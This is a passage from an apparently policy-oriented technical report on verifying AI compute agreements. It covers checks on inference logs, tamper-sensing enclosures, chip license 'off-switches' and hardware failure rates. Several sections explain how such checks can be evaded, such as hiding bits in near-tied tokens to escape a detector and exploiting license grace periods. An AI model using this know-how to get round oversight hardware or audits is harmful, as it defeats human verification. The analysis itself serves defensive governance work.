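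A single mismatched token is almost no evidence of tampering, because between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one. Rounding mostly changes which token is chosen when the leading candidates are nearly tied. When they were far apart, fewer than 0.1% of honest tokens differed, so a mismatch there is stronger evidence. The researchers therefore computed seven scores, each requiring a different minimum distance between the candidates, and averaged them.

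No honest stream set off this alarm in 1,000 simulated streams per model. The alarm detected every stream that used the simpler attack, typically after 6 to 14 answers. The better attack used the seed to find near-ties and hid information only there. Within 250 answers, the alarm detected this attack every time on one model, where it hid 0.026 bits per token, but never on another, where it hid 0.030.

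The 1% guarantee also depends on the model, the software and the mix of requests staying as they were when the verifier estimated q. A routine update could invalidate the guarantee and cause false alarms. An operator that supplied deliberately noisy traffic for the estimate would make its cheating harder to detect, so the verifier needs a trustworthy source of honest examples.

### Removing the differences

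Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that the verifier needn't tolerate any mismatches. On NVIDIA GPUs, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit as long as the hardware type, model weights, software versions, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. Different cards of the same type also gave matching results. The only true randomness came from atomic operations, in which parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. These operations appeared only in certain routines for compressed models.

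The operator would therefore have to log those five items, and only the batch size changes while the model is running. The verifier wouldn't need the same chips, because Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on ordinary processors. In one test, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values without an error.

Exact reruns would make a mismatch much more informative. Suppose the log records a batch size of four, but the output matches a rerun with five. The log entry is wrong, and the verifier can investigate whether a logging bug miscounted or the operator added an undeclared fifth request. Some neighboring batch sizes give identical outputs, so reruns won't catch every false entry. If an old software version reproduces the output, a forgotten update is a likely explanation.

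Memory errors and logging bugs would remain even with such logging, so Cankaya goes too far in concluding that it removes any plausible deniability about the numbers. The experiments also covered only finished models running on NVIDIA chips. Training uses atomic operations more often, although deterministic alternatives exist. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs on the same input differed from the first run. The paper attributes this to the order of operations on the chip but doesn't identify the routine responsible. Operators could also use whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results on CPUs and GPUs this way, but operators would have to change how they run their models.

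### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would be expensive, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fraction p of the records is flawed and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance that all n are good is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300, that is about 4.9%, so the verifier has a 95.1% chance of finding at least one flawed record. If all 300 are good, the verifier can rule out a flaw rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

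In the example data center, 1% of the work equals 200 chips running full time. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or 20 chips, takes about 3,000 checks. Cankaya estimates that rerunning 3,200 answers from a large model every day would need about three server processors, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate a GPU's rounding. The verifier should draw the sample from the hashes it already holds and count missing data as a failed check. Otherwise the operator could delete its false records and leave only good ones to sample.

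The formula assumes that checks are always correct. If checks detect only half of the false records they examine, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1% of records, and the verifier needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. False alarms do more damage because if 1% of honest records fail for innocent reasons, an honest operator has a 95% chance of at least one failure in 300 checks. An operator who falsifies 1% of records has the same chance of failing when the checks are error-free.

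The verifier can tolerate a few failures, but it will then miss more cheating. The table assumes that 0.1% of honest records fail by accident and that checks recognize every false record.

| Failures tolerated in 300 checks | Chance of flagging an honest operator | Chance of catching an operator with 1% false records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 96% |
| One | 4% | 84% |
| Two | 0.4% | 64% |

More checks improve both columns if the verifier also adjusts how many failures it tolerates. But the parties can't choose that number sensibly, or agree on a fault rate, until they measure how often honest records fail on the operator's own hardware and software.

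## Broken seals and triggered tamper sensors

The enclosures that protect monitoring hardware from physical tampering can give ambiguous signals, because a careless repair can set off the same alarm as an intruder drilling into the enclosure.

### What each protection measures

A passive seal is a label, coating or block of resin that changes irreversibly when somebody opens or removes it. It has no electronics, so an inspector has to look at it to check its state. If the seal is broken, missing or different from the one on record, the inspector treats that as an alarm. Some resins contain a random mix of particles that is hard to copy, which makes a substitute easier to spot. A broken seal doesn't show when it broke, and the last inspection may have been months ago. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing the seals and round-the-clock cameras that nuclear inspectors use, and add that data centers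 typically already have the cameras.

A conductive mesh detects intrusion electronically, without an inspector. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a battery-powered circuit monitors the enclosure continuously. This arrangement is common in hardware security modules, which are small protected computers that store encryption keys. One IBM module sits inside a flexible sheet printed with four layers of fine conductive tracks, and hard resin covers the sheet. A hole through the sheet will very probably cut a track. The resulting change in resistance triggers an alarm, and the circuit erases the keys.

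Immler and colleagues built a cover that needs no battery. It uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), which turns tiny manufacturing differences into a number that nobody can easily reproduce. The cover has two layers of crossing tracks, and the capacitance (the ability to hold electric charge) varies slightly from one crossing area to the next. A circuit under the cover takes 128 readings of these differences and computes a key from them. At the factory, the device encrypts its data with this key and then discards the key. Each time the device starts, it measures the cover again and rebuilds the key. If somebody has damaged the cover, the key comes out wrong and the data stays unreadable.

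This design can therefore raise an alarm if the key fails at startup or if the sensors detect a change while the device is running. A cut track, a short circuit, or a capacitance that changes by more than 15% of the average counts as an alarm.

Radio sensing can protect a whole server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how strongly signals at 500 frequencies traveled from one to the other. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so an inserted needle, a moved cable or an open lid changes the pattern. The researchers compared each measurement with a reference recorded when they knew the server was intact:

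deviation = average over all frequencies of [1 − 2ab ÷ (a² + b²)]

Here a is the current signal strength and b is the reference strength. The deviation is 0 if nothing has changed and approaches 1 if the two patterns are very different. At a frequency where the signal has doubled, for example, the term in brackets is 0.2. Any deviation above a chosen threshold counts as an alarm. Staat and colleagues also treat a loss of power to the monitor as an alarm, because someone could have altered the monitor while it was off.

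### One threshold and two kinds of error

Noise, heat and moving parts keep the radio deviation above zero even when nobody has touched the server. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues measured how much a single fan interferes with detection in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025). A robot lowered a needle 0.3 mm thick into a desktop computer at 250 positions, to a depth of 2 cm. The researchers set the threshold at the largest deviation they had seen without the needle, and then switched on the fan.

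| Condition | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, higher threshold | 0% | 77% |
| Fan on, same threshold, tuned reflectors | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, threshold reset, tuned reflectors | 0% | 23% |

With the original threshold, the fan alone caused false alarms in most readings of an intact computer. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed three out of four needles. Neither setting would be much use in a data center, where fans run all the time.

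The last two rows show the effect of adding a panel of 64 small reflectors that can change how radio waves travel through the case. The researchers searched for a panel setting at which the fan had little effect. This greatly reduced how much the fan raised both error rates, which no choice of threshold could have done.

Even a false alarm rate of 2.4% would be far too high for continuous monitoring. A system that took one reading a minute would raise about 35 false alarms a day in every computer. If it required three alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, there would be about seven false alarms a year. But a change in temperature can last for hours and would affect all three readings. The zeros in the table are also weak evidence, because the researchers chose each threshold so that none of their own untampered readings would exceed it, and readings from the next day might.

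Staat and colleagues had earlier tested a running server for ten days, switching its processors between idle and full load about every three hours. The processor temperature varied by more than 20 °C. Before the test, they recorded 300 normal measurements and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold set to give no false alarms, laboratory equipment detected a needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, and radio chips costing less than $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

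These results are much better than those in the table, but the test was easier. The needle was 1 mm thick and went in 4 cm. The laboratory equipment also measured a band 7 GHz wide, while the fan test used only 20 MHz. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also missed no needles when they used 7 GHz, but they wanted a narrower band because such wide signals can conflict with radio regulations.

A PUF enclosure also has a threshold, which is the number of wrong readings the device will correct before it builds the key. Immler and colleagues found that at room temperature, noise made a reading wrong at most about 0.1% of the time. With 128 readings, up to 12% of startups would contain at least one error, so a device that tolerated none would often lock out its owner. Extreme temperatures typically caused fewer than three to five errors, but a hole 0.3 mm wide should change at least 23 readings, and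 one such hole changed 47.

That is a wide gap in which to set the limit, although it narrowed to 8 wrong readings when the researchers tried to repair the damage. In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) explain that error correction works on damage from drilling as well as on noise, so an enclosure that corrects too much will accept a cover with a hole in it.

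### Heat, vibration and ageing

Immler and colleagues measured 115 covers, mainly to learn how much the covers differ from one another. They tested the effect of temperature on three covers, using one measuring circuit, from −20 °C to +60 °C. After compensation, the readings in a representative group moved by less than 130 units. The device sorts readings into intervals about 500 units wide, so its design could tolerate this drift.

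To imitate ageing, the researchers repeatedly dried the covers at up to 110 °C and then exposed them to 90 °C at 85% humidity. Most readings returned to within 30 units of their original values. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which the team had not fixed in place as it would in a finished product. The researchers did not age the measuring circuit, so the results are little evidence of how an entire device would age.

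The environmental tests did not include vibration. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues list temperature, humidity and vibration as innocent causes of drift, but their experiments varied only the fan. Staat and colleagues acknowledge that a device in the supply chain may go through far greater temperature changes than their server did, along with humidity, vibration and mechanical shocks. An AI server would face some of these in transit and then years of vibration from its own cooling equipment, so ten days of data from an office building are not enough to estimate its false-alarm rate.

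Both teams suggest updating the reference as the hardware ages. Immler and colleagues would record the cover again in the field. Staat and colleagues would renew the radio reference gradually, but they warn that this needs further study for possible attacks. Under an agreement, whoever records the new reference decides what counts as an intact device. If the operator recorded it alone, the update could hide earlier tampering, so the verifier would want to be present and to keep the old reference for comparison.

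### Innocent triggers in security modules

Security modules have used tamper sensors for decades, and their makers certify them under an American standard, FIPS 140. At the top two of its four levels, a module must detect physical attacks and respond by erasing its secrets. The fourth level also requires protection against abnormal conditions. Immler and colleagues compared two certified versions of a Hewlett-Packard module, and the only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erases its secrets outside a certain temperature range. The more secure version therefore has one more possible cause of false alarms.

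False alarms are a particular risk during shipping, because the manufacturer has to switch on a battery-powered monitor before the module leaves the factory. Transport often brings more extreme temperatures and more vibration than normal use, and one IBM module has an operating range of only 10 °C to 35 °C. Immler and colleagues explain, without giving a rate, that these conditions make false alarms more likely, and that such devices therefore usually travel by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs.

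The battery can also run out, in which case the module loses its secrets and nobody can guarantee that it remained intact. Maintenance is another likely cause. Staat and colleagues cite the documentation for an Amazon security module that has a removable cover and an internal switch that erases its keys. A technician who lifted the cover would presumably erase the keys, just as an intruder would. Reseating a card in a server with radio sensing would probably trigger an alarm as well, since the radio can detect a moved cable.

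Defects can look like tampering too. In a few of the 115 covers, Immler and colleagues found unusual readings that they attributed to tiny cracks in the copper from folding the flaps too tightly. If such a crack later grew in service, it could cut a track as a drill would.

An investigator could often separate these causes if the enclosure had kept its readings. Temperature shifts the capacitances together, while a hole mostly affects the tracks that cross at one point. Immler and colleagues could estimate from the pattern where they had drilled. A change confined to a fold would suggest a crack, and a drilled hole there would usually be visible. To check for a flat battery, the investigator would look for a voltage that had fallen over weeks. The operator should also have a temperature record from the shipping box or a work order for the repair. These records are weaker evidence than the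 sensor readings because the operator could have written them afterwards.

Outsiders can also cause false alarms. Staat and colleagues note that jamming the radio would trigger the tamper response, so it wouldn't help an attacker who wanted to probe the server undetected. But it would be very useful to a third country trying to sabotage the agreement. A metal case gives some protection against outside signals, but the verifier should still have a radio receiver outside the case. If that receiver recorded a strong signal at the moment of the alarm, jamming would be a more likely explanation than a needle probing the server.

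### Leaving a trace or disabling the chip

When an enclosure is tamper-evident, people decide how to respond to signs of tampering. Petrie and Aarne consider such an enclosure sufficient for verification, which aims to ensure that nobody can tamper with many devices unnoticed. It would not stop a government that had decided to break the agreement openly. To stop such a government, they argue, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the intruder can remove the controls.

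The mildest response to a triggered sensor is to erase the keys. More drastic options include capacitors that send a destructive voltage through the chip and antifuses (tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently). Petrie and Aarne also mention nanothermite, a reactive material that would burn the chip from its surface. These methods take effect at once, whether or not the alarm is genuine.

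Suppose every chip in the example data center has its own enclosure, and each enclosure raises a false alarm once in a hundred years on average. A data center with 20,000 chips would then have about 200 false alarms a year. If the response is destructive, the operator loses 200 working chips a year and the jobs they were running. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low false-alarm rate per chip could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands.

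Destruction may also remove the evidence that would explain the alarm. If the device erases its sensor readings along with its keys, or burns the circuit that held them, laboratory examiners will have less evidence to study. An operator that had tampered could then blame a faulty sensor, and an honest operator might be unable to show that its sensor was faulty.

One partial solution is to send out the sensor readings before anything goes wrong. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip frequently transmit an "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate any chip that stops sending it. If the signal also carried the latest sensor readings and battery voltage, the verifier would have a record up to shortly before the alarm. The final reading might still be missing, because a responsive enclosure has very little time to act.

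False alarms are harder to prevent when a tamper sensor must respond quickly. Immler and colleagues estimate that one set of readings from their cover takes about 38 milliseconds. Averaging ten sets cuts the noise by about 70% but takes 384 milliseconds. That delay is acceptable at startup, but Petrie and Aarne think some attacks require a response within about a millisecond. A self-destruct circuit may therefore have to act on its first reading, without the second check that an inspector can make of a passive seal.

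Petrie and Aarne propose several sensors that can each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't succeed by disabling just one. But ten such sensors would cause roughly ten times as many false alarms as one. Requiring two to agree would reduce false alarms but increase missed detections. Until someone measures these rates on AI servers, erasing a key that both parties can later replace seems much better than destroying the chip.

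### Why AI servers are hard to enclose

O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. AI chips produce far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for NVIDIA's B200. An enclosure between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the enclosure surrounds the cooling plate too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through without a direct line of sight, or a sealed loop of liquid that passes its heat to a second loop at the boundary. Neither idea has the track record of the modules IBM sells.

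Repairs are an even bigger problem, because each one may require breaking a seal or switching off a sensor. The table uses the failure rate given earlier for a large cluster, about ten unexpected hardware failures a day per 20,000 chips.

| What the enclosure surrounds | Enclosures in the example data center | Average time between failures inside one |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 20,000 | 5½ years |
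| A server with 8 chips | 2,500 | 8 months |
| A rack with 72 chips | 278 | 4 weeks |
| The whole site | 1 | 2½ hours |

Some of these failures would need only a restart. Even so, a rack that nobody was allowed to open might have about 40 failures in three years. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spares so that the rack can keep working after several chips have failed. They think this would be easier in NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, where the chips connect through a central hub, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip complicates the routes between the others.

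Sealing each chip avoids most of the need to open seals, makes the protected circuits harder to reach, and can be done early in the supply chain, before the chip reaches the operator. But building the protection into the chip requires the manufacturer's cooperation and probably years of design work. A rack enclosure could follow standard dimensions and be ready sooner, though one successful break-in would expose all 72 chips inside.

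The size of the enclosure also affects the consequences of false alarms. At one false alarm per enclosure per century, the same set of chips would lead to 200 investigations a year in single-chip enclosures, 25 in server enclosures and about 3 in rack enclosures. If every alarm destroyed all the chips inside, the loss would be about 200 chips a year in each case. In practice, large enclosures would probably do worse, since they have more surface to monitor and more moving parts inside.

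In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed a tamper-resistant module containing a full GPU as a goal for future projects. It cites estimates from leading firms that protection against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop. It also notes that FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, was not written explicitly with such attackers in mind, so a rival government could not use an existing certificate to judge how much to trust an enclosure.

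Other 2026 proposals rely on larger boundaries. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks in a building with controlled entrances, mainly to prevent the theft of AI models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes monitored facilities where cameras record the work and inspectors initially have continuing physical access to the chips. This avoids most of the heat problem and lets technicians replace a failed part without destroying anything. But if technicians have to open a rack every few hours, an open door is no longer enough by itself to suggest tampering. Inspectors have to check each opening against the camera footage, the repair order and the serial numbers of the parts removed and installed.

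## Usage limits that stop a chip by mistake

Attestation, logs and seals give the verifier information, and people decide how to respond. A usage limit acts automatically, so if it breaks, it may stop a chip that nobody meant to stop or let a chip keep running without permission.

### How a license keeps a chip running

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every AI chip. Each block controls something the chip can't do without, such as an addition or the routing of data, and each goes through the same cycle independently:

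1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero, so the chip can't yet do useful work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licenses.
3. The issuer signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the license is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
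5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until another license arrives.

The permission has to expire on its own because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. A national regulator or a group of countries that have signed an agreement could issue the permission.

Petrie estimates that even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100. To run the chip without a license, someone would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Adding blocks makes this harder, but it also makes it more likely that an honest operator is locked out by accident, because a single block that wrongly stays shut can make the whole chip's results useless.

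### What can go wrong at each step

A faulty random number generator may repeat a number. An old license for that number would then work again, which could let the chip run without permission. A cheat might bias the generator to cause this, and Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness to prevent it. The issuer can check the requests it receives for repeats, which suggest a fault or cheating because two random 128-bit numbers almost never match by chance. The generator is probably faulty if the operator keeps asking for new licenses despite the repeats, but cheating is more likely if the requests stop and other records show the chip still working.

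A license can also get lost on its way back, or reach the wrong block and fail the signature check. The issuer can safely resend it, because each license works with only one number and the block generates a new number after using it, so an operator gains nothing by pretending that a license was lost. To tell a lost license from a deliberate refusal, an investigator needs the issuer's records and proof of delivery. If the issuer holds a signed copy, the problem was in delivery, but if the request arrived and the issuer never signed a license, the issuer needs to explain why.

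When the operator can't reach the issuer, all the chips at the site miss their renewals at once. The cause might be a cut cable, a fault at the issuer or an attack by a third country, and an issuer that wanted to stop the chips could fake any of these. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup. A courier would also help identify the cause, because an issuer with a genuine network fault should still be willing to sign numbers delivered by hand. If the issuer lost every copy of its signing keys, the chips would stop permanently.

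A defective counter may stick at zero, which keeps the block shut despite a valid license, or stick above zero, which keeps it open forever. An attacker could try to make a counter stick above zero by disturbing the chip's voltage or aiming a laser at it. One block stuck open is weak evidence of such an attack, because an attacker would need to defeat thousands, but hundreds stuck open on one chip would be hard to explain by wear. Petrie also suggests circuits that detect this kind of attack and reset the counter, but an ordinary dip in voltage might trigger them too.

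An alternative block has no random number generator and counts its licenses in antifuses, one-way connections that some self-destruct circuits also use. Petrie allows for 2,000 of them, enough for a license a day for five years with 175 to spare. But every restart resets the chip's usage allowance to zero and may use up an extra license. A chip that restarted more than about once every ten days could therefore run out early and lock itself permanently, even if nobody had done anything wrong.

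In all these cases the operator would see a chip that had stopped or was producing wrong results, and ordinary hardware faults also cause both. Petrie leaves logging each block's actions to future work, but the log is needed from the start to identify the cause of a failure. An entry such as "no license received", "signature invalid" or "counter reset" would rule out most other explanations.

### Fail closed and fail open

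When a device breaks, it stops the chip if it fails closed and lets the chip run unchecked if it fails open. The security blocks mostly fail closed, because they start at zero and stay there without a valid license. In *flexHEG*, a talk on requirements for such hardware, Dalrymple (2025) makes the same choice for physical attacks, saying that a device somebody cuts open "should fail bricked", or become useless.

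If a usage limit fails open, meaning the chip keeps running when the limit breaks, an obvious way to cheat is to break the limit and blame wear. A limit that fails closed stops the chip instead, so a saboteur could use the same excuse after disabling a chip. But failing closed makes it easier to find out what caused the failure, because an operator will report a stopped chip quickly and help investigate, while having little reason to mention a limit that no longer works.

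Failing closed is riskier when the evidence for locking the chip is weak. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that locks unless it can show it is close enough to an approved landmark server. A damaged cable could slow the server's replies and shut down a data center that hasn't moved.

### How often a large job would stop

Suppose a training job uses 10,000 chips and halts if any one of them loses its license. If q is the chance that a given chip is wrongly locked on a given day, and the chips fail independently, the chance of a halt that day is:

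P = 1 − (1 − q)^10,000

Nobody has measured q for AI chips, so the numbers here are assumptions. Let q be 10 in a million, of which 9 come from renewal problems and 1 from a defective block. A grace period lets a chip work for three more days after a missed renewal, and staff fix 99% of renewal problems in that time. A defective block stops the chip even with a grace period.

| | Average time between halts | Chance of at least one halt in 30 days |
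|---|---|---|
| No grace period | 10 days | 95% |
| Three-day grace period | 92 days | 28% |

Nearly all the remaining halts come from defective blocks, which a longer grace period wouldn't prevent. The rate of one in a million may be too low for these. The earlier estimate for a large cluster was about five unexpected hardware failures a day per 10,000 chips. If the blocks caused 0.5% of those failures, in line with their share of the chip's area, the rate would be about 2.4 in a million per chip per day. A design flaw would add to that rate and could affect every chip at once.

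Even without a grace period, wrongful lockouts would cause only about one in fifty of the job's interruptions, so lost time is a fairly weak objection to licensing at these rates. A larger worry is that the operator can't tell which interruptions, if any, were deliberate.

The independence assumption also leaves out failures that stop every chip at once. If the issuer goes offline for a day and there is no grace period, all 10,000 chips lock. With a three-day allowance they would keep running, unless the site also lost power. They would then restart with an allowance of zero and no way to renew it, so a storm that cut both the electricity and the network would make the grace period useless.

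### What the grace period gives a cheat

An operator that has decided to break the agreement can use the same three days by cutting its own connection, reporting an outage and continuing to run its chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would complete about 10^24 operations in that time, a tenth of the European Union's 10^25 threshold. The gain is limited if this happens once, but if the full grace period returns after every reported outage, ten outages would be enough to reach the threshold. The parties would therefore do better to agree on a total number of grace days per year.

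The allowance in Petrie's design also counts operations rather than hours, so an operator could collect daily licenses for chips it claimed were idle, then use the unused operations all at once after the issuer stopped signing. Capping the counter would prevent this.

Smugglers would gain much less from a grace period, because a chip loses its allowance as soon as somebody unplugs it to move it.

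Longer grace periods also slow down an emergency stop. Dalrymple wants authorities to be able to change the rules on a chip about every ten minutes so they can respond to an AI catastrophe. Licenses that last for days are too slow for this, because the issuer can only decline to renew them and wait for them to expire.

### When the operator suspects sabotage

So far the verifier has had most of the reasons for suspicion, but a usage limit gives the operator at least as many. If 10,000 chips stop in the last week of an important training run, the operator will probably first suspect the rival government that helps issue the licenses.

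China's government raised such fears in 2025 about the H20, a chip that its maker, NVIDIA, says has no off-switch. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the chip, which the company had designed to comply with American export rules. The summons came about two weeks after the United States had allowed H20 sales to resume (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The regulator cited unnamed American experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology to track chips and disable them remotely, and it demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

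In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator identified no specific flaw and didn't allege that anyone had ever shut down an H20. Geopolitechs attributes the summons mainly to American plans for location checks. It notes that a summons isn't normally a penalty under Chinese law but can lead to a formal security review. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some Chinese companies had to remove its chips. Suspicion of the H20 had commercial effects even without a review. By August 12, the authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the chip, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

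NVIDIA denied on the day of the summons that its chips contained backdoors, and then argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that chips should never have them. It compared a kill switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. NVIDIA argued that a hardwired switch is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would exploit.

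The denial couldn't settle the matter, because nobody can prove from outside that a chip has no hidden switch. But the regulator had published no evidence that one existed. NVIDIA's argument about a single point of failure applies less to a license scheme's thousands of independent blocks, which are hard for a thief to defeat, than to the issuer's keys or a flaw that every block shares. Petrie would mix blocks of several designs so that one flaw couldn't unlock a chip, but a flaw in any one design might still lock it.

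NVIDIA repeated the denial when it announced its fleet software. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that NVIDIA made this software compulsory for some foreign customers on the same day that it announced a new team for national security and global intelligence. Together, these moves are unlikely to reassure a Chinese regulator, even though monitoring software isn't an off-switch.

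### The case for limits that can be enforced

Verification works only if the threat of punishment keeps the operator honest, and supporters of usage limits start from this weakness. Aarne and Petrie point out that a government could let some of its chips "go missing", move them to a secret data center and claim they were lost. As long as some chips really do get lost, the claim is hard to disprove. If the missing chips can't get licenses, they are useless wherever they are, so the parties no longer need to know whether the loss was an accident. This is the best argument for usage limits as an answer to the attribution problem.

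Enforced limits would also make it harder for a country to abandon an agreement suddenly. Aarne and Petrie add that if each bloc could disable much of the others' computing power, countries that had fallen behind in AI would have leverage to negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology. Dalrymple accepts that governments should control which computations a chip can run, provided that the policies are public and nobody has a secret way to control the chip.

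Aarne and Petrie reject letting one bloc build the license mechanism for another's chips, because deliberate flaws could restrict those chips in unexpected ways. They also describe how a state could secretly free its own chips and then refuse to approve anyone else's. Partly for this reason, they think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable.

One proposed remedy is to accept a license from any of several major states, so that a chip stops only if all of them refuse. This protects operators well against sabotage and an issuer's outage. But it undermines licensing as a safeguard against missing chips, because a state that had hidden its own chips could sign licenses for them. If every state had to sign, hidden chips would stop, but any single state could also stop everyone else's chips. Requiring two signatures out of three prevents a single state from doing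 either, though two states could still combine against the third.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest a less severe lockout. A chip whose license had expired would fall back to basic rules that still allowed small computations, and perhaps models the parties had already approved as safe. A hospital using an approved model could keep running it while investigators worked out why the license had lapsed. They expect this fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions, so the first chips with usage limits might have to stop completely.

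## How often AI hardware fails and what patterns of failure reveal

A failed check or a torn seal is suspicious only if it happens more often than accidents would explain, so the verifier needs to know the accident rate. Nobody has measured that rate for a device that monitors an arms agreement on AI, because nobody has deployed one. However, companies that train AI models lose money whenever a chip stops, and several have published counts of what went wrong. Those counts cover GPUs, memory, cables and servers doing ordinary commercial work, and a tamper sensor or a license block could be much more or much less reliable than a GPU.

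### Failure rates in large fleets

The best-known figures on AI hardware failure date from 2024, when Meta reported on training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) recounts that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them. GPU faults accounted for 30.1% of all interruptions and faults in the chips' memory for 17.2%.

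In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) later reported 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware again caused 78% of interruptions, but the mix of faults had changed. Faulty GPU computation had dropped from the top cause to fourth, partly because Meta was isolating malfunctioning chips faster. Devices on the servers' internal connections, which had caused almost no trouble before, now caused 18%, partly because of a firmware bug in storage drives. An accident rate measured on one version of a system may therefore not apply to the next.

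The infrastructure company Lablup helped run a smaller, newer cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days, five of them in the links between chips.

In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues at the University of Illinois (2025) instead counted error messages serious enough to interrupt a job or need an engineer, using the logs of Delta, a research supercomputer. If a chip repeated the same message within five seconds, they counted it once. They also recorded how many chips the staff had to replace.

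The table converts all these counts to the same unit. For Meta's newer job it assumes eight GPUs per server, which is usual.

| Fleet | Period | What was counted | Per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 419 interruptions | 0.47 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | Not given | Interruptions | 0.29 |
| Lablup, 504 B200s | 55 days | 17 failures | 0.61 |
| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | 14,821 serious errors | 37 |
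| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | 4 replacements | 0.01 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | 1,821 serious errors | 21 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | 2 replacements | 0.02 |

The first three rows agree fairly well. At those rates, the example data center with 20,000 chips would have 6 to 12 interruptions a day, in line with the earlier estimate of ten. But the two A100 rows describe the same chips over the same period, and one rate is about 3,700 times the other. An agreement that allowed a certain number of "failures" would therefore be almost meaningless unless it defined the word.

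Reported failure rates can differ even when the definitions are similar. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs. That is 0.8 per 1,000 chips per day, nearly three times the rate of their smaller job. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM hardware failure rate of 2 to 5% a month, and many of those failures need repair by the supplier.

Rates also differ between chip models, and newer chips are not always more reliable. One processor on the A100, which takes over tasks from the driver software, produced 3,857 serious errors on Delta. The same processor on the H100s produced three. Cui and colleagues credit better drivers and tighter packaging. On the other hand, uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on each H100, mainly because it has more memory. (The H100s were also newer, and at first researchers used them rather little.)

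### What engineers know about the causes

Meta put only 7 of 678 interruptions in its "unknown" category, but that understates how many were unexplained, because some of the other categories are symptoms rather than causes. "System reboot", "kernel fault" and a timeout in the communication software together make up about a fifth of the total. Salpekar and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel faults could have come from hardware, software bugs or particular workloads. A reboot usually cleared them, so there was little reason to look further.

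ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published the largest set of incidents. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 778,135 training jobs over three months. ByteDance's system identified 38,236 explicit failures, where an error message points to the source, and 5,948 implicit ones, where a job hangs, slows down or produces nonsense. The paper doesn't give the number of chips behind these totals, so readers can't calculate a failure rate per chip.

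Their data on causes are more useful here. In one month, the company's largest jobs hung 26 times. Infrastructure caused 21 of these hangs and the users' own code caused 5. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, infrastructure caused 21 and user code caused 41. So the same symptom can have quite different causes, even when the investigators own the machines, can open anything and have no reason to suspect each other.

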